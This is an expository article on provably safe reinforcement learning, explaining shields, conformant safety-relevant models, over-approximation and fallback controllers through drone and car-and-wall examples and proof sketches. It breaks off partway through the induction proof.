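# Provably safe reinforcement learning with safety-relevant models and fallback controllers

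## What provably safe reinforcement learning promises

Provably safe reinforcement learning trains controllers by trial and error while blocking every action that could break a stated safety rule, such as a rule that a drone must not hit a building or that a car must keep its distance from the car ahead. A component called the shield tests the learner's actions against a model of what could happen next and stops any that fail from reaching the motors. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark of these methods, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) reserve the name for methods with a hard guarantee, meaning one that allows no violations, that holds both during and after training.

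The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything safety-relevant that the real system can do, the written rule covers the harms it is meant to prevent, and the shield's sensor readings match the true state. If any of these conditions fails, the drone can crash even though the proof is mathematically correct.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the current state of its environment at each step and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. The states are the cells of the grid, and the actions are moves north, east, south and west. Wind makes the outcome of a move uncertain. From one cell, a move north takes the drone one cell north with probability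 $p$ and into a building with probability $1-p$.

The standard formal description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, T, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r$ is the reward for a transition. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and the aim of learning is a policy that maximises the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards

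$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

Many algorithms work through a Q-function. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Given the Q-function of the best possible policy, the agent would only have to take the highest-valued action in every state. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, approaches that function by correcting a table of estimates after each step. The rule, which Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, set out, has two parts. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$. It first computes the gap between what just happened and what the table predicted,

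$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a),$$

where the maximum runs over the actions $b$ available in the new state. It then adds $\alpha\delta$ to the entry $Q(s,a)$; the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. To find out which actions are good, the agent also has to try some that look worse. A common recipe, called ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε.

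This is dangerous because the update rule changes only the entry for the state and action that just occurred, so the estimate for "drive over the cliff" falls only after the car has driven over the cliff. Estimates for earlier actions also fall slowly. Suppose the table starts at zero, a crash gives a negative reward, and the car is at a point where it is too late to stop and all three available actions end in a crash. Because the rule takes the maximum over the next actions, the estimate for the action that led there can fall only after the agent has tried all three, crashing each time, and then reached that point again. Modern systems replace the table with neural networks, which generalise between similar states and may need fewer crashes, but the agent still learns about crashes by crashing.

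García and Fernández (2015) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable, so avoiding such states altogether requires knowledge from outside the interaction. Their recurring example is a robot helicopter learning to hover. Random actions may crash it constantly, and it cannot recover from a crash by itself, which violates the assumption in some learning theory that the agent can always return to an earlier state.

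A second problem is that the usual objective, expected return, is an average and can hide a rare disaster. García and Fernández reproduce a three-state example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and another has $310 + 2\gamma$. Maximizing expected return selects the first policy, even though its worst-case return is $44 + 2\gamma$ and the second's is still $310 + 2\gamma$.

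### Three grades of safety

Safe reinforcement learning is a much broader field than provably safe reinforcement learning. Krasowski and colleagues sort its methods by how strongly they ensure safety, into those with soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees.

Methods with soft constraints put safety into the objective and let the agent explore freely. The simplest version subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens. In a more careful version, constrained optimisation, the agent maximises expected return subject to conditions of the form $h_i \le \alpha_i$, such as a limit on the variance of the return. These methods are attractive because the agent learns the safety aspects from experience, so the designer needs no model of the system. Most work in safe reinforcement learning uses soft constraints.

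An agent that maximises expected return will sometimes risk a penalty for a large enough reward. If a crash carries a penalty of 100 points and a shortcut has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, the expected penalty is 0.1 points, so the agent gains on average by taking any shortcut worth more than that. Constraints on averages can also be met while single runs end badly, and García and Fernández object that such criteria do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. Krasowski and colleagues add that a hand-written reward may leave out a detail that the agent then exploits, that a trained policy can fail in states unlike those it was trained on, and that an agent may learn to act safely while ignoring its task. Early in training, the agent is free to do anything. None of this matters much in a simulator, where *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*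 (2025) considers soft safety appropriate. The review also considers it appropriate where the constraints express preferences or where the system can recover from a violation, such as a slight overshoot in speed.

Probabilistic guarantees bound the chance of a violation. They need a probabilistic model of the system, or enough data to build one, and they suit cases where nobody can put firm limits on measurement errors, modelling errors and disturbances. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample a finite set of possible dynamics and require the agent's behaviour to satisfy the constraints under all of them. They derive a high-probability guarantee of safety throughout learning, under regularity conditions on the system, and also tested the algorithm on real robots. *ProSh*, by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), gives a weaker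 guarantee but doesn't need a model. It keeps sampled actions safe in expectation, with a bound during training that depends on how accurately a learned component estimates future cost.

A probabilistic guarantee still allows a small chance of violation, which grows the longer the system operates. If each step carries an independent risk of one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one violation over ten thousand steps is about 63 percent. A controller that acts ten times a second completes those steps in under seventeen minutes. Könighofer and colleagues therefore usually state such guarantees over a finite number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

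Hard guarantees rule out all violations, but they require the most knowledge of the system. The designer must supply a model that contains every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, with limits on all disturbances and errors. The model can be much simpler than the full MDP, as long as it errs on the side of including too much. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable where no such model exists. Wider limits on disturbances and errors make the system more cautious because fewer actions pass the safety test. The guarantee also does not cover task performance, since a drone that never takes off satisfies a rule against collisions.

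Sometimes a realistic model makes a hard guarantee impossible. A drone cannot be guaranteed to avoid another aircraft that flies erratically enough, and a car can be hit while standing still. Designers then weaken the safety rule. In driving and robotics, they often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count an unavoidable collision caused by somebody else as a violation. This is a reasonable standard for a car, but it makes "provably safe" a narrower claim than the words suggest, and how much narrower depends on the rule.

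### Why checking the finished policy is too late

According to Jin and colleagues, the two main routes to a guarantee are to verify the policy for all possible states or to safeguard its actions online. The first route allows unrestricted training, with verification afterward. Krasowski and colleagues exclude methods that only verify learned policies from their survey, because a proof about the final policy does not cover the thousands of earlier policies that the agent ran during training. If training takes place on a physical robot, those earlier policies can cause damage before verification starts. Fine-tuning after deployment has the same problem, since each update produces a policy that the old proof does not cover.

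This objection matters much less when all the training happens in simulation and the policy then stays fixed. In that case, verifying the policy after training is a sensible plan. However, Jin and colleagues note that when other things in the environment move, verifying a policy for all states with acceptable effort often yields only probabilistic guarantees. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026), a paper on such statistical verification, attributes loose bounds on the violation rate partly to the difference between the states an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. Some states are so rare that the agent is unlikely to meet them often enough in training, and trying to visit them all can be infeasible.

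### The loop with a shield

Online safeguarding adds a shield to the ordinary learning loop, between the agent's policy and the environment. The agent observes the state and its policy proposes an action. Before the action is executed, the shield uses its model to work out which states could follow. If all of them are acceptable, the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the shield substitutes a safe action or moves the proposed action to the nearest safe one. A common substitute is the action of a fallback controller, a separate and often crude controller that can keep the system safe from wherever it is. The environment then responds to the executed action, and the agent learns from the result. In a variant, the shield instead offers the agent only safe actions to choose from.

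"Acceptable" has to mean that the system can still avoid a crash, not just that it hasn't crashed yet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a car heading for a cliff. One step before the edge, the car has broken no rule, but no action can save it. The shield must therefore force the car to slow down early enough to keep it out of every state from which it can't avoid the fall. The guarantee then follows by induction. If the system starts in a state from which safety is achievable, and every permitted action leads only to further such states, then a safe action is available at every step and the system never reaches a forbidden state. The starting condition matters because a shield switched on one step before the edge can't prevent the fall.

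This argument does not depend on how the policy works or how well it has learned. An untrained network that outputs noise is as safe behind the shield as a fully trained one, so the guarantee covers training from the first step. The designer has to model the dangerous part of the world but does not have to analyse the neural network.

Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate the effect with their delivery drone, which now shares a grid with a second drone that the shield's model treats as actively trying to collide with it. Over five training runs, the agent without a shield collided repeatedly before it eventually learned to avoid the other drone, while the shielded agent had no collisions. This confirms that the method works as proved in a small world whose rules the designers wrote, but not that a model of a real drone in real wind is correct. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a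 shield can keep the system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has correctly classified the object ahead, and that it gives no protection against a state the model wrongly marks as harmless.

### Origins

Researchers have discussed risk in reinforcement learning since at least the 1990s. In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) derived a counterpart to Q-learning that minimises the worst-case total cost instead of the average. García and Fernández report that Gaskett later tested the method and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. The method also protects only the learned policy, and the learner still has to discover the worst case somehow during training.

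Control engineers started with a model instead. In 2014 Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, built on earlier work that computes a safe region of states, within which some control can keep the system despite any disturbance up to an assumed limit. The learner may do anything inside the region, and the safe control takes over at the boundary. They were concerned that too wide a limit would leave the learner a tiny region, while too narrow a limit would void the guarantee. They therefore estimated the disturbance from flight data, with a band of two or three standard deviations (95.5 or 99.7 percent confidence), and shrank the region when observations fitted the estimate badly. Krasowski and colleagues classify the method as provably safe, although a bound at 95.5 percent confidence looks rather like a probabilistic guarantee. The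 distinction between the two depends on how far one trusts the bound.

García and Fernández surveyed safe reinforcement learning in 2015 and divided its methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. Shielding belongs to the second group. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, had first proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety properties while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017 and published the conference version in 2018. In the same year, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently introduced a closely related scheme that uses a theorem prover for the checking. When Krasowski and colleagues surveyed the literature a few years later, they found 620 papers on safe or verified learning, of which 47 met the definition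 of provably safe.

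## The safety-relevant model

A shield needs a description of what each action might lead to. The MDP provides this, but it also includes rewards and probabilities that the shield doesn't need. Rewards are irrelevant because a crash breaks the safety rule however much reward the agent collects first. Probabilities are irrelevant under a hard guarantee, which rules out any action that could cause a crash, however unlikely. The safety-relevant model omits both and lists only the possible next states for each state and action.

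### The exact version

Jin and colleagues define the model as a transition system $(S, U, F)$. $S$ is the same set of states as in the MDP, and $U$ is a set of inputs that includes all the agent's actions. $F$ is a set of triples $(s,a,s')$, each of which means that action $a$ in state $s$ can lead to state $s'$. A triple belongs to $F$ if and only if the MDP allows that transition. The shield works with the set of all successors of a state and action,

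$$F(s,a) = \{\, s' \in S : (s,a,s') \in F \,\}.$$

For the delivery drone that the wind may blow into a building, $F(s,\text{north})$ contains two states, the next cell to the north and the collision. The set is the same whether the wind causes a collision half the time or once a year.

The definition also counts some transitions of probability zero as possible. Jin and colleagues leave $T(s,a,s')$ undefined for a transition that the structure of the environment rules out, such as a jump across the grid. They reserve $T(s,a,s')=0$ for a transition that may occur, even if it is highly unlikely, and they keep it in $F$. This convention makes more sense when the probabilities are estimates than in a finite MDP with exactly known probabilities, where an event of probability zero almost surely never happens. For example, a wheel slip that happens once in a thousand steps has about a 37 percent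 chance of not appearing in a thousand recorded steps, which would make its estimated probability zero. Continuous quantities raise a similar issue, because the wind always has some speed even though each exact speed has probability zero.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) follows the more common convention of keeping only successors with a probability above zero. This is harmless if the probabilities are right. But if they are estimated from a thousand recorded steps in which the wheels never slipped, the model omits slipping, and the shield will allow actions that are safe only while the wheels grip.

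Some agents, including that of Jin and colleagues, use a second model of the environment for planning. The planning model only has to return a plausible next state and a reward, and if it is wrong the agent performs worse. The safety-relevant model must give the shield every possible next state, because a missing one can cause a crash.

### A car and a wall

A car drives towards a wall along a road divided into cells. Its state is a pair $(d,v)$, where $d$ is the number of cells between the car and the wall and $v$ is its speed in cells per step. At each step the driver brakes ($a=-1$), holds the speed ($a=0$) or accelerates ($a=+1$). The car cannot reverse, so its new speed is $v' = \max(v+a,\,0)$. The distance then falls by $v'$. The car has crashed if the distance is negative. At $d=0$ it is right in front of the wall but has not touched it.

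On a dry road each action has exactly one outcome:

$$F_{\text{dry}}((d,v),a) = \{(d-v',\,v')\}.$$

On a slippery road the car may slide one cell further than intended whenever it moves:

$$F_{\text{slip}}((d,v),a) = \begin{cases} \{(d-v',\,v'),\ (d-v'-1,\,v')\} & \text{if } v'>0,\\ \{(d,\,0)\} & \text{if } v'=0. \end{cases}$$

A full MDP for the slippery road would also contain a slip probability and a reward, perhaps for parking quickly and close to the wall, but neither affects $F_{\text{slip}}$.

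An action can be safe under one model and unsafe under the other. Suppose the car is one cell from the wall at speed 1 and the agent chooses to hold its speed. Under the dry model, the car moves to $(0,1)$, where it can still brake to a halt, so the action is safe. Under the slip model, it may also end up at $(-1,1)$, which is a crash, so the shield must block the action and make the car brake.

### Conformance and abstraction

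The exact model keeps every state of the MDP, which is feasible for a grid of 49 cells but not for a robot arm, whose joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many values. The model is also exact only relative to the MDP, which can itself describe the machine poorly.

Krasowski and colleagues therefore require the model to be conformant, meaning that it contains every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. It may also contain behaviours that the real system cannot produce. A model or set that contains everything the real system can do, and possibly more, is an over-approximation. They require the model to over-approximate both the randomness in the system, such as gusts of wind, and the designer's ignorance, such as not knowing exactly how heavy the drone's parcel is. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) combines designing controllers that have formal guarantees with fitting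 conformant models to robots ("reachset-conformant identification").

An abstraction is a model that leaves out detail, usually by treating many real states as one. Alshiekh and colleagues build theirs with an observer function $f: S \to L$, which assigns each state of the MDP one label from a set $L$. Their controller for a water tank, for example, has three labels for the water level: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99. The abstraction is an automaton, a simple machine that moves between internal states as it reads the current label and action. These internal states can store information about the past that the current label lacks. The automaton must accept every sequence of labels and actions that the MDP can produce, and it may accept others. It can be finite even if the MDP has infinitely many states or the designer knows the MDP only approximately.

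The safety rule determines which variables the designer can leave out of the model. In the cart-pole problem, a standard test in control, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The full state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and speed. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues require the pole to stay within about 12 degrees of upright. The equations for the pole do not contain the cart's position or speed, so the model can drop both without any loss. The researchers leave the cart's position to the learner, which receives a penalty if the cart strays more than 2.4 metres. If the safety rule also required the cart to stay within 2.4 metres, the model would need all four variables.

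Dropping a variable that influences the remaining ones is harder, because the model then has to allow for every value the missing variable could take. Suppose a detailed model of the road records which cells are icy, and the car slips only on those. A designer who removes the ice map has to assume that any cell could be icy, which gives $F_{\text{slip}}$. The new model is smaller and still conformant, but it makes the car drive on dry cells as if they were icy.

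### Why a model may include too much but not too little

The case for over-approximation is a short argument about sets. Let $R(s,a)$ be the set of states that can really follow action $a$ in state $s$, and let $D$ be the set of states from which the system can stay safe. The shield approves the action if $F(s,a) \subseteq D$. If the model is an over-approximation, then

$$R(s,a) \subseteq F(s,a) \subseteq D,$$

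so whatever really happens next, the system is still in $D$. The shield may refuse a safe action because of an outcome that exists only in the model, but it will never approve an unsafe one. Krasowski and colleagues express this by distinguishing the actions verified as safe, $A_\varphi(s)$, from the actions that are in fact safe, $A_s(s)$. With a conformant model, $A_\varphi(s) \subseteq A_s(s)$.

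An under-approximation omits some real outcomes, so the first step of the argument fails. The shield can still establish that $F(s,a) \subseteq D$, but the outcomes missing from $F$ may lie outside $D$. On an icy road, the dry model is an under-approximation. A shield using it allows the car to hold its speed one cell from the wall, and the car crashes if it slips. The dry model may be right on 99 steps out of 100, but a safety guarantee must hold on every step.

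The model can safely include outcomes that cannot happen, but not actions that the car cannot take. If the modelled brakes can cut the speed by 2 in one step when the real brakes can cut it by only 1, the shield will let the car approach the wall too fast, because its safety check is based on braking that the car cannot do.

Extra outcomes in the model make the shield more restrictive. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a case where their shield must forbid closing a valve because the abstraction allows the water level to fall, although the level might stay where it was and no harm would follow. The restriction can grow quickly with the number of steps the shield looks ahead. Jin and colleagues consider an obstacle that can move at most one cell per step on a grid. By the third step it could be in any of up to 25 cells, more than half of each grid they used, and a shield that must avoid all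 25 leaves the agent little room. A tighter model would require knowing something for certain about where the obstacle is going.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game in which the environment tries to force a violation using any behaviour the abstraction allows. They deliberately count it as a win for the shield if the environment does anything the abstraction excludes. This is the right setup, because a shield that had to guard against everything would never let an action pass. But the proof gives no guarantee once the real system does something the abstraction excludes. A designer's ability to detect this in time, or to test beforehand that the model conforms to the real system, depends on the data available about that system.

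### Adding disturbances to simple dynamics

For drones, cars and robots, engineers usually start from equations of motion and add a term for whatever the equations get wrong. In the form that Krasowski and colleagues give,

$$\dot{s} = m(s) + b(s)\,a + w, \qquad w \in W,$$

where $\dot{s}$ is the rate of change of the state, $m(s)$ describes how the system moves on its own, $b(s)\,a$ is the effect of the action, and $w$ is a disturbance. The designer doesn't have to know $w$ at any moment, only a bounded set $W$ that always contains it. The model then includes every motion that some disturbance in $W$ could produce.

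Krasowski and colleagues use such a model for one of their test problems, a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are two position coordinates, two velocities, the tilt and the tilt's rate of change. The disturbance has two components, which act on the horizontal and vertical acceleration. The model replaces the nonlinear equations of motion with a linear approximation around the hovering position, which makes the computation much easier. On a real drone, the approximation gets worse as the drone tilts, and $W$ would have to be large enough to cover that error as well as the wind.

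Krasowski and colleagues expect results from such small problems to carry over to real machines, because engineers often reduce a complicated machine to a simple model plus a disturbance. The construction is rigorous if $W$ contains every disturbance. A designer can make $W$ smaller by letting it depend on the state and action or by estimating it from data, as Akametalu and colleagues did, but future disturbances may be larger than any in the data.

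### Cutting the state space into cells

Another approach divides the continuous state space into finitely many cells and treats each cell as a single state. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues define the transitions between cells by

$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \iff \text{some state in } C \text{ can move to some state in } C' \text{ under action } a.$$

The cell model is an over-approximation because a transition from even one point in a cell counts as a transition of the whole cell. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, proves that a strategy that is safe on the cells is also safe on the original continuous system.

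Merging states can make the shield disallow safe actions. In the car example, suppose a designer merges distances in pairs, so that $d=0$ and $d=1$ form one block. Holding speed 1 on a dry road takes the car from $d=1$ to $d=0$, but causes a crash if the car starts at $d=0$. The block therefore has a transition to the crash, so the shield disallows the action at both distances, even though it is safe at $d=1$.

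Computing these transitions is the hard part, because deciding whether $C \xrightarrow{a} C'$ holds means determining whether any of the infinitely many points in $C$ can reach $C'$. The 2023 paper covers hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden jumps. Its main example is a ball that a player must keep bouncing. The player chooses ten times a second whether to hit the ball. A hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up, and each bounce removes a random share of the ball's speed. Whether a transition exists is decidable for this ball, but an exact answer may take doubly exponential time. With trigonometric functions in the equations, the problem becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case.

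Only one of the two ways around this keeps the hard guarantee. It computes a set that is certain to contain every point reachable from a cell. Brorholt and colleagues did this with the tool JuliaReach, which took 41 hours on a grid of 3.6 million cells. A run with a coarser time step took more than 24 hours and classified the ball's starting state as unsafe, because the over-approximation had become too loose.

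Brorholt and colleagues' own method simulates evenly spaced points in each cell and records which cells they reach. With 16 points per cell, it took 19 minutes on the same grid. But simulation can miss transitions, so the result is an under-approximation of the cell transitions. If the only sample in the car's block were at $d=1$, the method would find no crash, and the shield would let a car at $d=0$ drive into the wall. They acknowledge that their strategy is not necessarily safe and that they cannot give hard guarantees. On a coarser grid with only 4 points per cell, they found a run in which the ball stopped bouncing despite the shield.

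With 16 or more points per cell, Brorholt and colleagues found no such run in a million episodes. They attribute this to the accuracy of the sampled transitions and to the grid, which often absorbs small errors. This is strong statistical evidence, though at 99 percent confidence it is still compatible with up to about five failures per million episodes. They used an agent that acts at random because a trained agent may have learned to act safely and would then rarely test the shield. But an agent in training looks for reward, and if a gap in the shield lay on a high-reward route, the agent might reach that gap far more often than a random one would.

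Another of their results shows how errors from the grid and from sampling can offset each other. For an electronic converter that must keep its output near 15 volts, a coarse grid with two sample points per dimension produced a shield, and they found no violation in testing. With three or four points per dimension on the same grid, the algorithm classified the starting state as unsafe and produced no usable shield. The likely explanation is that the grid was too coarse for a proof and the sparser sampling missed the transitions that would have ruled out a shield. The shield seems to have worked, but it had not been proved safe.

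### Choosing better coordinates

A finer grid can tighten a loose abstraction, but the number of cells grows quickly. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) change the coordinates instead. In their example, an object circles a round obstacle without ever getting closer to it, so every path is safe. On a coarse square grid, however, each cell next to the obstacle contains some point that moves into a cell overlapping the obstacle, so the adjacent cell also counts as unsafe. The same reasoning then applies to its neighbours, and eventually to every cell on the grid. If the designer describes positions by angle and distance from the obstacle's centre, the distance never changes. The rows of the grid then line up with the motion, so no cell outside the obstacle leads to one inside it.

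To find a cell's successors in the new coordinates, the method maps the cell back to the original coordinates, applies the dynamics there and maps the result forward again. For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in free flight. This shrank the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and cut the computation time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. In a satellite problem with several obstacles, changing the coordinates to angle and distance reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300.

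They prove that a shield computed in the new coordinates is also safe in the original ones. The proof assumes that the set of successors computed for each cell is complete, but their implementation uses the sampling method from 2023, which doesn't guarantee this. The savings were therefore measured on shields without a hard guarantee. A rigorous tool should also benefit from the reduction from 520,000 cells to 650, because it too has to examine each cell. Finding good coordinates takes some insight. For the ball and the satellite, they knew a quantity that stays constant, but for the cart-pole they had to fit a curve to a rough first attempt at the shield.

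### One point per cell

Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, partitions the state space of a simulated aircraft that flies at several times the speed of sound. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass, and the partition has about 10,000 cells. Each of the 20 actions combines one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings. The aircraft must stay within hard limits on air pressure, structural load, heating and Mach number. An offline computation removes every cell from which no action both respects these limits and leads to another remaining cell. The agent may then choose only actions that keep the aircraft in the remaining cells.

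Rastgoftar claims that this guarantees safety during both learning and execution, but computes each cell's transitions from a single representative state, with no disturbance. Each cell and action therefore has exactly one successor, although an aircraft near the edge of the cell can end up outside that successor. The argument thus shows that the abstract states stay within the permitted set, but not that the aircraft does. The training procedure also includes a rule for resetting the simulation after a violation of a hard limit, which would be unnecessary if the guarantee covered the continuous motion. In the plotted flight, the aircraft recovers from a bad starting angle without breaking any hard limit.

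Rastgoftar leaves uncertainty to future work. A rigorous version would have to cover every point in each cell and every disturbance within some bound. Ten thousand cells in four dimensions give only about ten intervals per variable. On a grid that coarse, the transitions added by this coverage might leave no permitted cells.

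## Checking an action against the model

As with the car heading for the cliff, an action can be unsafe even if none of the possible next states is a crash. Suppose the car from the previous section is five cells from the wall on a dry road at speed 2, and the agent accelerates. The car moves three cells to $(2,3)$. It has not hit the wall, but it is now going too fast to stop in time. Full braking takes it to $(0,2)$ and then to $(-1,1)$, and no other choice avoids the crash.

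Roboticists call $(2,3)$ an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines it as a state from which every path the vehicle can follow eventually passes through a forbidden state. A state with even one escape route is therefore not an inevitable collision state, but the vehicle still has to follow that route. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints now from states that keep satisfying them under a particular policy. At $(1,2)$ on a dry road, the car stops in time if the policy brakes but hits the wall if the policy holds its speed.

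To check an action, the shield relies on a controller whose behaviour the designer knows. The learning agent's own policy is a poor basis for the check because it changes during training and sometimes chooses actions at random.

### The safety controller and its domain

Jin and colleagues define such a controller formally. At each time step $t$, a controller $C_t$ assigns a set of actions $C_t(s)$ to every state $s$. For some states the set is empty, which means that the controller has nothing to offer there. The remaining states form its domain,

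$$\mathrm{Dom}(C_t) = \{\, s \in S : C_t(s) \neq \emptyset \,\}.$$

The safety specification is a sequence of safe sets $S^S_t$, one per time step, because the set of permitted states can change. A gateway, for example, is forbidden while the gate is closed and permitted once it opens. $C$ is a safety controller if, for every $t$,

$$\mathrm{Dom}(C_t) \subseteq S^S_t,$$

$$F(s,u) \subseteq \mathrm{Dom}(C_{t+1}) \quad \text{for all } s \in \mathrm{Dom}(C_t) \text{ and } u \in C_t(s).$$

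The controller's domain contains only safe states, and every action the controller allows leads only to states where it again allows at least one action. Together, these conditions exclude inevitable collision states. For example, $(2,3)$ cannot be in the domain because braking is the only action that avoids an immediate crash, and it leads to $(0,2)$, where every action causes a crash.

The shield's test follows directly. It approves action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ if and only if

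$$F(s,a) \subseteq \mathrm{Dom}(C_{t+1}).$$

An action for which the model lists no successors would pass the check, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Jin and colleagues therefore let the controller offer only actions with at least one successor, and the shield needs the same restriction.

The shield can approve actions that the safety controller would not choose. For example, if the controller can only brake, the shield still approves acceleration far from the wall, because the car can brake afterwards. A crude controller restricts the agent only to the extent that it works from fewer states. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) illustrates this with a point that moves in a plane with limited acceleration and has three possible emergency manoeuvres: stop, swerve to one side or swerve to the other. Each manoeuvre certifies only the states from which it works, so replacing one with another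 gains some states and loses others. The paper's method checks several manoeuvres and accepts a state if any of them works.

Jin and colleagues also define a whole policy as passing in a given state only if every action it might take passes, even one it takes with probability zero. An ε-greedy policy can take any action, so it passes only in states where all actions are safe. This requirement is stricter than necessary for a shield in operation, and their rule for executing actions tests only the action the agent has picked.

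### The car's safe states

Let the safety controller brake fully at every step. From speed $v$ on a dry road, the car travels $v-1$ cells, then $v-2$, and so on down to zero. It therefore needs

$$d \ \ge\ (v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1 \ =\ \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

On a slippery road, the car may slide one extra cell on every braking step in which it still moves. From a speed of at least 1 there are $v-1$ such steps, so the condition becomes

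$$d \ \ge\ \frac{v(v-1)}{2} + (v-1) \ =\ \frac{(v-1)(v+2)}{2}.$$

A stationary car only needs $d \ge 0$. The smallest safe distances are:

| Speed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Slippery road | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

These states satisfy both conditions for a domain. None of them is a crash, and braking from any of them leads to another. On the dry road, a car with $d \ge v(v-1)/2$ that brakes ends up at speed $v-1$ with a distance of at least

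$$\frac{v(v-1)}{2} - (v-1) \ =\ \frac{(v-1)(v-2)}{2},$$

which is the distance it needs at its new speed. The same calculation works for the slippery road.

The shield blocks acceleration at $(5,2)$ under both models because too few cells would remain to stop. On the dry road, accelerating leads to $(2,3)$, which leaves two cells, but stopping from speed 3 requires three. On the slippery road, it leads to $(2,3)$ or $(1,3)$, which leaves at most two cells, and stopping requires five.

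Whether the car may hold its speed at $(4,2)$ depends on the model. Under the dry model, the car moves to $(2,2)$, where it needs only one cell to stop, so the shield allows the action. Under the slip model, it may reach $(2,2)$ or $(1,2)$, and stopping from speed 2 takes two cells. Because $(1,2)$ leaves only one, the shield blocks the action and the car has to brake, whether or not the road is slippery. At speed 2, the car must be at least three cells from the wall to hold its speed under the dry model and at least five under the slip model.

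In this example, full braking gives the largest domain of any controller, because every other action leaves the car faster and closer to the wall. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) considers shields that use the largest domain and proves that they refuse no action unnecessarily. If a fixed policy sometimes takes a refused action in some state, it is not guaranteed to stay safe from that state. This result holds relative to the model, so the refusal at $(4,2)$ is still unnecessary if the road is actually dry. A shield with a smaller domain also refuses actions that are safe according to its own model.

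### Why approved actions keep the system safe

Krasowski and colleagues describe the check without committing to a particular controller. Their safety function is

$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is verified safe},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The actions with value 1 are the provably safe actions $A_\varphi(s)$, which, as before, lie within the actions that are in fact safe:

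$$A_\varphi(s) \subseteq A_s(s) \subseteq A.$$

If the road is dry but the shield uses the slip model, holding speed at $(4,2)$ belongs to $A_s$ but not to $A_\varphi$.

There is a similar nesting for states. $S_s$ contains all states that satisfy the safety specification, and the provably safe states are those with at least one provably safe action,

$$S_\varphi = \{\, s : \varphi(s,a)=1 \text{ for some } a \in A \,\} \subseteq S_s .$$

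The state $(2,3)$ is in $S_s$ because the car has not crashed, but it is not in $S_\varphi$. A valid safety function must also account for what can happen after the next state, so if $\varphi(s,a)=1$, every state in $F(s,a)$ must be in $S_\varphi$. The safety controller's test has this property because every state in the controller's domain has at least one action that passes, the controller's own.

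Proposition 1 of the survey states that if the system starts in a provably safe state, some sequence of provably safe actions keeps it in $S_s$ until the end of the episode. The proof shows by induction that $s_t$ is in $S_\varphi$ at every step, which is sufficient because $S_\varphi \subseteq S_s$.

The base case is the assumption that the starting state $s_0$ is in $S_\varphi$. It fails at $(2,3)$, for example, where no action passes the check. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives the same condition for safety filters, which is what control engineers call shields of this kind. The system must start inside the set in which the fallback controller can keep it.

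For the induction step, suppose $s_t \in S_\varphi$.

1. By the definition of $S_\varphi$, there is an action $a_t$ with $\varphi(s_t,a_t)=1$. The shield executes such an action. This assumes that the shield knows the state $s_t$, that the check finishes in time, and that no unverified action can reach the motors.
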